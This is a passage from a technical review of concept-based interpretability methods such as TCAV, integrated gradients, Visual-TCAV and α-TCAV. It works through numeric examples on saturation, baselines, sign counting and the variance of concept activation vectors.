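In the saturated example, with $c = 0$ as the baseline, the distance to $c = 2$ is 2. The slope is 5 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so the average is 2.5 and the result is $2 \times 2.5 = 5$. Removing the stripes would lower the output by the same amount. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 points is usually within 5% of the true value.

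The result has to be 5 because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the values for all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If only one quantity changes, running the network twice gives the same number without any gradients. Integrated gradients are useful for dividing the total among several features that change at once. With stripes and mane both at 1 and a baseline that has neither, each gets 2.5, whereas the gradient and removing one feature alone both give zero.

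The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. In the saturated example, a baseline of $c = 0.5$ gives 2.5 and a baseline of $c = 1$ gives 0. In the threshold example, a baseline of $c = 0$ (stripes absent) gives 0 because the logit is the same there as at $c = 0.5$, so integrated gradients miss the threshold effect. A baseline of $c = 1.5$ gives $-2.5$, which means that the photograph's logit is 2.5 lower than it would be with more stripes.

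Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image. This is sensible for pixels, but *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) points out that no rigorous theory determines the best baseline, and that a baseline that works for one image may fail for another. For a concept, the ideal baseline would be the same photograph without the concept, but that picture is hard to make.

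The points along the path are a further problem, because the network may never produce such activations. Suppose that one activation equals 2 in daytime pictures and 0 at night, and a second does the opposite, so real pictures give either $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$. Let the output be

$$10 \cdot \max\big(\min(a_1, a_2) - 0.5,\ 0\big).$$

The output is zero for every real picture, but the straight line from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ passes through $(1, 1)$, where the output is 5. Integrated gradients along this line assign $-5$ to the first activation and $+5$ to the second. These sum to zero, as completeness requires, but both come from a response that no real picture triggers.

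*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about models of physical systems. An average state may never occur in nature, and even a path between two possible states may cross impossible ones. A long step along a CAV could likewise reach activations that no real image produces. The plain gradient largely avoids this risk because it measures sensitivity at the activations of a real photograph.

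Some papers, including *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024), use integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient in TCAV.

### Measuring the whole curve

One can also try many step sizes and plot the effect against step size. Recent work on language models does this with steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations to change what the model writes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the curve for a simplified model, using the difference of means as the direction, and tests the predictions on eleven language models.

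In the simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steps get longer. The curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, so it contains both a threshold and saturation. The probability of most individual words instead rises to a peak and then falls, so a short step and a long step can have opposite effects on the same word. In the language models, the concept's curve was mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where long steps made the model produce stray punctuation.

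The logits of the simplified model are weighted sums of the activations, so each logit changes at a constant rate and its derivative gives the exact effect of a step of any size. Only the softmax is nonlinear, so whether a gradient misses an effect can depend on whether someone measures logits or probabilities. In real transformers the logits also change nonlinearly, because the network rescales its activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that after a very long step the output no longer depends on the input text, so the experiment measures only the effect of the step's direction.

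They also found an effect that a derivative misses. In the simplified model, which they assume to be perfectly trained, the slope of the average prediction error is exactly zero when steering begins. A short step in either direction makes the predictions worse by an amount proportional to the square of the step, so the error curve is U-shaped, with the trained model at the bottom. All the language models they tested showed the same shape. TCAV uses the output for one class rather than the average error, so this isn't a direct failure of TCAV, but a class logit can also have a peak or a valley.

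In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) built an audit for bias on Kim and colleagues' definition of sensitivity but estimated it from finite steps. They first bring the input to a neutral point by removing any of the concept it already has. They then steer it by 11 strengths from $-1$ to 1, fit a straight line to the outputs, and take its slope as the sensitivity. They set the step length by how widely ordinary texts spread along the concept direction, which is better founded than aiming for a certain size of effect.

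The fitted slope is a reliable estimate of the derivative at the neutral point only if the output changes in a roughly straight line over the whole range. Otherwise it measures the effect of a finite change, which is often an advantage. If the neutral point is $c = 1$ and the steps range from 0 to 2, the fitted slope is 2.5 in both the saturated and the threshold example, where the derivatives at the photographs were zero. But for a symmetrical valley such as $(c - 1)^2$ the fitted slope is 0, so a model would pass the audit even though its output changes with every step.

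In one test, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether loan applicants were a bad credit risk. Changing the stated gender in the profile shifted the predicted risk by only 0.7 percentage points, while the slope along the gender direction was 5.1 points, with men rated as the higher risk. The test compared this slope with the effect of editing the prompt, not with a gradient at the original text, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary TCAV sensitivity would have missed the dependence on gender.

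Drawing such curves for an image network takes little extra work. One can shift the activations of a few dozen zebra photographs along the CAV, up to the distance between the average activations for striped and plain pictures in either direction, and plot the logit at each step. If the lines are straight, the derivative was enough to predict the effect of these larger changes. If a line is flat at the original photograph, a drop toward fewer stripes indicates saturation, and a rise toward more stripes indicates a threshold.

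## What is lost when only the sign of each sensitivity is counted?

A curve of the logit along the CAV shows how large the effect is in each photograph, but TCAV keeps only the sign of the sensitivity $S$. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* treats the sign of $S$ as the direction in which the output changes and its magnitude as the rate of change, which TCAV discards.

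Three tiny classes of photographs show how counting only signs can mislead. Suppose that the logit is roughly linear around each photograph, so that a large $S$ means a large influence.

| Example | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Mean absolute value | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority effect | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 4, 4 | 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| Trivial effect | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
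| Split effect | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The minority effect is a miss. A score of 0.4 suggests a slightly negative influence, although two of the five photographs respond strongly.

TCAV can raise a false alarm, because a concept with a tiny effect gets the highest possible score if its sensitivity is positive for every input. That score is also fragile, since it would drop to 0 if every sensitivity fell to −0.01. Schnoor and colleagues list this jump at zero among TCAV's limitations, along with the fact that the score ignores magnitude.

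In the split effect, the concept strongly affects the logit in every photograph, but raises it in some and lowers it in others. For the class "taxi", yellow might raise the logit in photographs of New York cabs and lower it in photographs of London's black cabs. The count and the mean are both neutral, and only the mean absolute value reveals the effect.

### Choosing a summary

The mean absolute value doesn't show whether a concept supports or opposes the class, and noise adds to it instead of cancelling out. Sensitivities spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0 but a mean absolute value of 0.25, so an irrelevant concept would seem to have some effect. One photograph can dominate the signed mean. For example, the values 50, −1, −1, −1 and −1 average 9.2, although the concept lowers the logit for four of the five photographs.

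The last column of the table is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. Captum's documentation page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, defines its "magnitude" score this way. The page's sample output fits the definition, since the scores for two opposite CAVs, 0.66 and 0.34, add up to 1. But Captum actually computes plain averages, which would add up to 0 for opposite CAVs. The ratio corrects the minority effect, but it still gives the trivial effect a perfect score.

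A simple identity shows what to report next to the count:

$$\bar{S} = q\,m_+ - (1 - q)\,m_- ,$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the mean sensitivity, $q$ the TCAV score, $m_+$ the average size of the positive sensitivities and $m_-$ the average size of the rest. For the minority effect, this gives $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 1.54$. Reporting $q$, $m_+$ and $m_-$ separates all three examples and needs no further runs of the network. A histogram is better still, because it also shows outliers and clusters, and someone can then look at the photographs in each cluster to find out what they have in common.

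### Why count signs at all?

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain that TCAV counts only signs because nobody knows in advance what a large sensitivity is. The size of a sensitivity depends on choices unrelated to the concept.

Counting only signs discards the arbitrary scale of the activations. If all the activations are 10 times larger, and the next layer's weights are 10 times smaller to compensate, the mean sensitivity for the minority effect falls from 1.54 to 0.154, while the TCAV score stays at 0.4. Doubling all the logits doubles every sensitivity without changing which class has the highest logit. Doubling the length of the CAV also doubles every sensitivity, which matters for software that doesn't scale CAVs to length one. A mean sensitivity of 1.54 therefore can't be compared with a mean from another network, or even from another layer of the same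 network.

*CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark that tests explanations of text classifiers against measured effects of concepts, replaces the count with the raw sensitivity, citing Kim and colleagues' remark that a different metric could use magnitudes. But the measured effects are differences between probabilities, while the sensitivities come from logits. *CEBaB* therefore applies the tanh function to each sensitivity, which gives a value between −1 and 1. The two quantities then have the same range but still have different units. Tanh also makes strong effects hard to distinguish, since a sensitivity of 4 becomes 0.999 and one of 40 becomes 1.000. The point at which this starts depends on the arbitrary scale of the logits.

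A partial remedy is to use the difference of means at its original length:

$$S' = \nabla h(a) \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the average activations of the concept set and the reference set. $S'$ estimates how much the logit would rise if a photograph's activations moved by the average difference between striped and plain pictures. Rescaling the layer no longer matters, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the difference grows. One can then compare $S'$ with the gap between the zebra logit and its closest rival. If the gap is usually 6 and $S'$ is 0.05, stripes are unlikely to change many decisions, even if the TCAV score is 1. $S'$ is still only a local slope multiplied by a distance, so it fails under saturation like any other gradient.

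### What the count measures

The count isn't completely blind to strength. Suppose the sensitivities in a class follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The TCAV score is then

$$q = \Phi(\mu / \sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score thus measures the average effect relative to its variation between photographs. It is 0.69 if the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, 0.84 at one standard deviation, 0.98 at two and 0.999 at three. Among weak or erratic effects, a stronger one gets a visibly higher score. Among consistent effects the score is always close to 1 and can't rank them.

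This may help explain why experiments with planted cues have reached different conclusions about TCAV. Kim and colleagues found that the score tracked what their networks used. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, ran a similar test and found that it didn't. Schrouff and colleagues found significant scores for a feature that their network ignored. Their methods for establishing what the network used also differed:

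| Experiment | Planted cue | Standard of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | a printed caption | accuracy on pictures without captions |
| De Santis and colleagues | a letter in a coloured square | accuracy on pictures with the wrong letter |
| Schrouff and colleagues | the colour of a bar | change in the output after recolouring the bar |

### Captions

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on the captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying the share of random captions from network to network. They built one CAV from pictures of the class and another from images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

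For cabs, accuracy on pictures without captions suggested that all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the image's TCAV score was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose across the networks as the captions became less reliable, and so did the image's TCAV score. This is evidence that a count of signs can follow changes in how much a network uses a concept, although it comes from only four networks.

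The standard has a weakness, because removing the caption doesn't show what the network does when caption and image disagree. A network that follows the caption whenever there is one and uses the image otherwise would do well on pictures without captions, so the test would suggest that it relies on the image.

Workers did little better than chance (52%) with saliency maps from the two extreme networks, one trained with only correct captions and the other with only random ones. Whenever one of the two saliency techniques led them to the right answer, the other didn't. None of the workers saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people do better with TCAV than with saliency maps.

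### Tags

De Santis and colleagues used the same three classes, but put the cue and the object in conflict. They marked zebras with a Z, taxis with a T and cucumbers with a C, each in a coloured square of random size at a random position. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures. They then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, such as cucumbers with a T. Accuracy would stay high if the object mattered more to the network than the tag, and collapse if the tag mattered more.

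Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly misclassified as taxis. Even the network trained with a tag on every picture didn't use the Z, and instead classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra. Planting a cue therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so a positive control needs a check that it does.

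For the network trained without tags, the TCAV scores were right, with high scores for the objects and neutral or negative scores for the tags. For the other networks, both objects and tags scored high, even though accuracy showed that their relative importance changed a lot. The network trained with tags on every picture could hardly recognise the objects, so its high scores for objects come close to false alarms. In the networks trained with fewer tags, both concepts probably had some influence, so two high scores are correct but don't show which concept matters more.

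The choice of layer may be part of the reason. De Santis and colleagues computed their own measure at the last convolutional layer, after which these networks average each feature over all positions. If they also computed the TCAV scores there, and only a weighted sum follows the averaging, each run could only give a score of 0 or 1. Counting signs at that layer could not then have shown gradual changes in importance, though counting them at an earlier layer might have.

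### An irrelevant colour

The clearest false alarm comes from Schrouff and colleagues, who trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in noisy pictures. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was no help, and the network reached 100% accuracy on test pictures. To check that the network did not rely on colour, the researchers recoloured the bars, and the predicted probability changed by only 0.0011 on average.

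Even so, a linear classifier could predict the colour perfectly from every layer, and colour had a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the score doesn't reflect this because it counts only their signs. In repeated runs, the scores of irrelevant concepts often jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

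A small error in the CAV is enough to cause this. Suppose a layer has one activation for colour and one for orientation, and the logit is 10 times the orientation activation. A perfect colour CAV, $(1, 0)$, has a sensitivity of zero. But a CAV estimated from a limited set of pictures might be $(1, 0.02)$. Its sensitivity is 0.2 for every picture, so colour scores 1. With another sample of pictures, the CAV might be $(1, -0.02)$, and colour would score 0. The sensitivity along the orientation activation is 10, which is 50 times as large as 0.2, but orientation would also score 1. Averaging the runs brings the colour score back towards 0.5 if the errors vary in direction, but not if the example pictures tilt the CAV the same way every time.

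None of the three experiments could have revealed a miss like the minority effect, because none included a planted cue that mattered strongly in only some of a class's pictures. De Santis and colleagues came closest by tagging only a quarter of the training pictures for one network, but they then tested it only on tagged pictures. Researchers could test for such a miss directly by training a network on a class in which, say, a third of the pictures hide the object and show only a tag, and then computing the tag's TCAV score over the whole class. The argument that counting signs causes misses is still based mainly on arithmetic, whereas there is evidence from trained networks that it causes false alarms.

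### How Visual-TCAV uses magnitude

Visual-TCAV replaces the count with an estimate of how much of a class's logit comes from the concept. For one picture and one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Take the difference of means between the concept pictures and the reference pictures, and average it over all positions. This leaves one weight per feature. To get $p_i$, set the negative weights to zero and divide the rest by the largest.
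2. At each position $r$, multiply the picture's activations by the original weights and add up the products. Set negative sums to zero, then rescale them so that typical reference pictures give 0 and typical concept pictures give 1. The result, $M(r)$, is a map of where the network detects the concept.
3. Use integrated gradients, starting from activations of zero, to divide the class's rise in logit among all the activations. Drop the negative contributions. Rescale the rest so that they add up to this class's rise divided by the largest rise of any class. Call them $G_i(r)$.
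4. Combine the three quantities:

$$\text{attribution} = \sum_r M(r) \sum_i p_i\, G_i(r).$$

Suppose a picture has a single position and three features, which contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the top class. If the concept weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, the inner sum is $0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65$. If the map has a value of 0.8, the attribution is $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$.

Averaging over many pictures gives an attribution for the class. When a concept appears in only some of a class's pictures, De Santis and colleagues average over only those pictures. For example, they use only interior pictures to assess pews in churches. This avoids diluting a strong effect that occurs in a minority of pictures, but the result no longer shows how common the effect is.

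In the tag experiment, the attributions followed accuracy more closely than the TCAV scores did, and the unused Z tag received almost no attribution. The researchers also repeated the saliency test with the language model GPT-5 instead of human workers. GPT-5 picked the more important concept 98% of the time from Visual-TCAV's output, and 72% and 66% of the time from two kinds of saliency map. The comparison rather favours Visual-TCAV because its output includes a number for each concept.

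They also tested the method on larger networks by gradually removing the part of the activations along the CAV. In a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet, putting that part back raised the class logit by 4.23 on average over the whole process for the concepts ranked first, 0.49 for those ranked second and 0.02 for those ranked third. The attributions therefore seem to reflect the size of an effect on the output. However, the same CAV determined both the ranking and what was removed, so a CAV that mixed stripes with fabric could have passed this test.

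Using magnitudes this way has drawbacks. Because of the rescaling in step 3, the contributions to the top class always add up to 1, whether its logit rose by 2 or by 20. This makes pictures and networks easier to compare, but the attributions no longer measure the effect in logits. The attributions of different concepts also have no meaningful sum, because the same activations can count toward both "car" and "wheel".

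Visual-TCAV can also miss a concept because it keeps only positive evidence. If a network uses stripes to rule out "horse", Visual-TCAV gives stripes an attribution of about 0 for that class, the same as for an irrelevant concept. With TCAV, a score close to 0 would show that stripes count against "horse".

The attributions depend little on the choice of zero activations as the starting point. Starting from average activations or random noise instead changed them by less than 0.03 on average in three networks and left the pictures in nearly the same order.

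### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues stay closer to TCAV. They choose baseline activations $a'$, for example those of a black picture, and compute

$$\mathrm{ICS}(a) = \big[(a - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt ,$$

where $h$ is now the predicted probability of the class. The bracket is how far the picture lies from the baseline in the CAV's direction. The integral is the average sensitivity on the way there. If a picture lies 2 units further along the CAV than the baseline and the average sensitivity is 0.2, then ICS is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The class score is the average ICS over its pictures.

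Reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors, so "stripes" and "absence of stripes" get the same ICS. A positive value means the amount of the concept in the picture, whether high or low, raised the probability compared with the baseline.

The formula becomes simpler at the last layer of a network with two classes. With a baseline at which both classes are equally likely,

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2(v, w)\,(p - 0.5),$$

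where $w$ holds the weights of the final sum and $p$ is the predicted probability. In the two-activation example, the tilted colour CAV has a cosine of 0.02 with the weights. For a picture with $p$ close to 1, colour gets an ICS of about 0.0002 and orientation gets 0.5. The square all but eliminates the false alarm. In the trained network, too, colour scored close to zero, while orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. An average over both kinds of bar would have cancelled out, as in the split effect.

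But squaring also lowers the score when the CAV is merely imprecise. If the true concept direction matches $w$ exactly but the estimated CAV has a cosine of only 0.3 with it, ICS falls from 0.5 to 0.045, and an influential concept would be missed.

Something like this may have happened in a larger test. Schrouff and colleagues used pictures from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which show objects pasted into unrelated scenes. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. For each concept, they took its score in the network that needed it and subtracted its highest score for any class in the other network. The ideal difference for the TCAV count is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, larger is better. These are the median differences for two of the six concepts:

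| Concept and layer | TCAV count | ICS, baseline along the CAV | ICS, black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, earlier layer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Backpack, last layer | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bedroom, earlier layer | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Bedroom, last layer | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

At the last layer, ICS clearly separated the two networks, but the count didn't. The count's difference of 0.00 most likely means that the concept scored 1 in both networks, which would be a false positive in the network that didn't need it, though two scores of 0 would also give 0.00. Taking the highest score among ten classes also makes the ideal of 0.5 hard to reach, since one class may well score high by chance.

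At the earlier layer, the ICS difference for the backpack almost disappeared, although the object network had to recognise backpacks. The count was closer to its ideal value there, but its 95% interval ran from −0.19 to 0.86, so it wasn't reliable either. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that wide layers are the problem, because many directions can separate a few pictures. In the bar experiment, cutting the example pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the ICS difference from 45% to 15%.

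The table also shows how much the size of ICS depends on the baseline. In the middle column, the baseline is the picture's own activations minus 100 times the CAV. ICS is then the change in probability between the two points, so it measures the effect of a finite step along the CAV, and its size depends on the length of that step. Schrouff and colleagues note that a short step makes every concept look unimportant and a long one makes every direction look relevant. ICS is easier to read than a raw sensitivity because it is in units of probability, but a cutoff chosen for one layer or baseline doesn't carry over to another.

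Values for single pictures may be more useful than any summary of a class. In a study by Schrouff and colleagues, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". They were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with explanations of the class as a whole, and 82% when they also had each picture's ICS values. The task favours explanations of individual pictures, though, because participants judged one picture at a time.

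On real photographs, the TCAV score and ICS sometimes give different results, and there is no ground truth to show which is right. For the class "basketball" in an EfficientNet, concepts for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey all had a TCAV score of 1, while gender scored 0.85 and race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The high TCAV scores for gender and race may still not be false positives. An imprecise CAV lowers ICS, and the race CAV classified its example pictures with only 75% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the game concepts. Schrouff and colleagues rightly warn that their result doesn't prove the network unbiased.

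## Which real effects do random variation and significance tests hide?

A TCAV score depends on which random photographs are in the reference set, so two people who test the same concept on the same network can get different results. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a concept that scores 0.7 in one run and a neutral 0.5 in another.

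A layer with two activations is enough to show where the variation comes from. Suppose striped pictures average $(1, 0)$. In random pictures the first activation is always 0, while the second varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, for reasons unrelated to stripes. The difference of means then points along $(1, -e)$, where $e$ is the average of the second activation in the reference set. Ideally $e$ would be zero, but its standard deviation is $2/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ random pictures, which is 0.4 for 25 pictures and 0.1 for 400. Whether this matters depends on the gradient at each zebra photograph:

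| Gradient | Sensitivity | Chance of a negative sign, 25 pictures | Chance of a negative sign, 400 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $1 - e$ | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| (0.2, 1) | $0.2 - e$ | 31% | 2% |
| (0, 1) | $-e$ | 50% | 50% |

Stripes raise the logit in the second photograph, but with a small reference set the measured sensitivity often has the wrong sign. More random pictures fix that, but they don't help with the third photograph, where stripes have no effect, because TCAV counts only the sign. The measured sensitivity there shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative.

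### Stable directions, unstable scores

For the difference of means, the rate at which a CAV settles follows from the variance of an average. If the concept set stays fixed and the reference pictures are independent, the variances of the CAV's entries add up to

$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(v) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_R)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the activations in random pictures and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up its diagonal. Ten times as many random pictures cut the variance to a tenth. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that CAVs from logistic regression and SVMs follow the same $1/N$ rate for large $N$, under some technical conditions. The sensitivity of any single photograph inherits the rate, because it is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries.

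They tested this on four kinds of data. The image networks, mainly a ResNet-50, classified ImageNet photographs, with stripes, zigzags and dots as concepts. A small network used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. Two language models processed film reviews, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. Two image-text models matched zebra pictures to a caption. In each setting, they varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value on freshly drawn reference sets, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

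The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$ in all four, but the variance of the TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off largely to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, like the third photograph in the table.

That explanation is right for sensitivities of exactly zero, but those should be rare. If a class's sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, a more precise CAV leaves fewer photographs close enough to zero for noise to flip them, so the variance of the score should keep falling. The curves that the researchers fitted to their results partly bear this out. Each curve has the form $a/N + b$, and $\sqrt{b}$ is the standard deviation at which the score would level off with unlimited random examples:

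| Data and layer | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, earlier layer | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, later layer | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Census records, input layer | 0.27 and 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Census records, hidden layer | 0.23 and 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Film reviews, earlier layer | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Film reviews, later layer | 0.19 | 0.00 |

(The census rows give two SVM values, for "female" and "male".) The floor nearly disappears with the difference of means, except in one layer of the census network. These limits are extrapolations well beyond 300 examples, so the exact values mean little, but the gap between the columns is consistent.

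The SVM's directions also still varied, which borderline photographs can't explain. At the earlier ResNet-50 layer, the fitted variance of the SVM-based CAVs fell only from 0.79 with 10 random pictures to 0.50 with 300, while for the difference of means it fell from 0.73 to 0.03. Someone whose SVM-based scores keep changing should therefore try the difference of means before concluding that the concept is borderline.

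Using more concept pictures also stabilises the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that adding pictures doesn't make them better examples of the concept, so a thousand photographs of striped shirts could produce a stable CAV for fabric instead of stripes.

### Replacing the hard vote with a smooth one

Schnoor and colleagues model the noise for one photograph at a time. Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that the photograph would have with a noise-free CAV, and let $\sigma$ measure the noise contributed by a single example picture. With a CAV trained on $N$ examples, the measured sensitivity follows a normal distribution,

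$$S \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \sigma^2/N).$$

The model assumes that a small sample makes a CAV noisier but not systematically different. This assumption suits the difference of means better than it suits SVMs, because the number of examples affects how strongly an SVM can use distractors.

In ordinary TCAV, each photograph's vote is 1 if $S$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected vote is the probability that $S$ is positive, $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In multi-run TCAV, the user splits the $N$ examples into $s$ groups of $n = N/s$, trains a CAV on each and averages the votes. The expected vote becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\mu/\sigma)$. Because $n$ is smaller than $N$, this is closer to 0.5 than the expected vote in ordinary TCAV, unless $\mu$ is zero.

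α-TCAV trains one CAV on all the examples and replaces the hard vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$. A large positive $S$ still counts as almost 1 and a large negative one as almost 0, but an $S$ near zero counts as about half a vote. The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}, \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

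The first, $\alpha^*$, gives the same expected vote as multi-run TCAV with $s$ runs, with no more variance. For a neutral photograph, the variance is about a third lower. (An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at more than half, based on a rough approximation.) The second, $\alpha^\dagger$, makes the vote $\Phi(\alpha^\dagger S)$ equal to the probability that $\mu$ is positive given the measured $S$, if every value of $\mu$ was equally plausible beforehand.

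Smoothing can correct some of the errors that come from counting signs. The minority effect from the previous section has sensitivities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 4 and 4. With $\alpha = 1$, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.68, because each slightly negative photograph now counts as nearly half a positive one instead of zero. The trivial effect, with five sensitivities of 0.01, drops from 1.0 to 0.504. The split effect, with sensitivities of 3 and −3, stays at 0.5.

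However, these improvements depend on the scale of $\alpha$. $\alpha^\dagger$ sets that scale to the noise level, which shrinks as the user collects more examples. With enough examples, even a sensitivity of 0.01 is certain to be positive, and the trivial effect again scores close to 1. A calibrated vote measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity, so it can be very high for a concept that hardly matters.

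### A weak effect and 100 examples

Suppose that $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$ for one zebra photograph and that the user has 100 examples. The effect is real, so a noise-free CAV would give a vote of 1. One CAV trained on all 100 gives an expected hard vote of

$$\Phi(\sqrt{100} \times 0.04) = \Phi(0.4) = 0.655.$$

Five CAVs trained on 20 examples each give $\Phi(\sqrt{20} \times 0.04) = \Phi(0.179) = 0.571$. For the calibrated smooth vote, averaging over the noise in $S$ gives

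$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha^\dagger\mu}{\sqrt{1 + (\alpha^\dagger)^2\sigma^2/N}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.611.$$

If the user dismisses results of 0.6 or below, the expected multi-run result is dismissed and the other two are kept, although all three use the same network, photograph and number of examples. At a layer followed only by a weighted sum, every image in the class would get the same vote as this photograph, so the whole class's score would vary in the same way.

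A single analysis can of course land far from the expected value. Under the same model, the chance of exceeding 0.6 is:

| Method | Expected vote | Standard deviation | Passes if $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$ | Passes if $\mu = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, hard vote | 0.655 | 0.48 | 66% | 50% |
| Five CAVs, hard votes averaged | 0.571 | 0.22 | 29% | 19% |
| One CAV, smooth vote with $\alpha^*$ | 0.571 | 0.18 | 46% | 31% |
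| One CAV, smooth vote with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.611 | 0.28 | 56% | 40% |

Multi-run TCAV misses the weak effect most often, but it also produces the fewest false positives. The single hard vote detects the effect in two out of three analyses, but it would also accept an irrelevant concept half the time. With so few examples, no method is good at distinguishing a weakly influential concept from an irrelevant one.

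The smooth vote provides no extra information from a single photograph. It rises whenever $S$ rises, so a cutoff of 0.6 on the smooth vote is equivalent to a cutoff on $S$, and changing $\alpha$ moves that cutoff. More examples per CAV would help, and one CAV would need about 1,700 to get the sign right 95% of the time. Averaging more runs of 20 examples would not help in the same way, because the expected vote stays at 0.571 however many runs there are.

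### Many small runs or one large one?

The two papers give opposite advice on whether to split the examples across several runs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with modest reference sets for stable TCAV scores. In one experiment, they divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs, and the variance of the average score fell roughly in proportion to the number of runs. They recommend one large reference set only for users who need a stable direction, for example to steer a network. Schnoor and colleagues call splitting the examples statistically suboptimal and advise training a single CAV on all of them.

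The disagreement is mostly about what a score should measure. For the same weak effect, now with 2,000 examples, a hundred runs of 20 examples each give an average vote of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This result is very reproducible, but it makes a real effect look almost neutral. One CAV trained on all 2,000 examples gives the correct vote of 1 about 96% of the time. If the concept is irrelevant, the hundred runs do better. They give 0.50 ± 0.05, which is correct, while the single CAV still votes 0 or 1 at random.

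The calibrated smooth vote also does not converge for an irrelevant concept. When $\mu = 0$, the product $\alpha^\dagger S$ has a standard normal distribution for every $N$, so the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a fixed $\alpha$, the vote approaches 0.5 as the number of examples grows.

The user also has to estimate $\sigma$, which the model defines by how much one photograph's sensitivity changes between reference sets. The earlier version of α-TCAV instead estimated it from the spread of sensitivities between photographs for a single CAV. The two can be very different. At a layer where every photograph has the same sensitivity, that estimate would be zero even if the sensitivity changed from one reference set to another. Redrawing the examples and recomputing each photograph's sensitivity would measure $\sigma$ as the model defines it.

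That version tested the method on a ResNet-50 with dots, stripes and zigzags, using 1,000 images and 50 repeats. After rescaling the sensitivities to a typical size of 1, a smooth vote with $\alpha = 1$ had 8% to 13% of the variance of multi-run TCAV. It also pulled the scores towards 0.5, which can itself reduce variance, since a score that was always 0.5 would have none. One estimate took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for multi-run TCAV with 50 runs.

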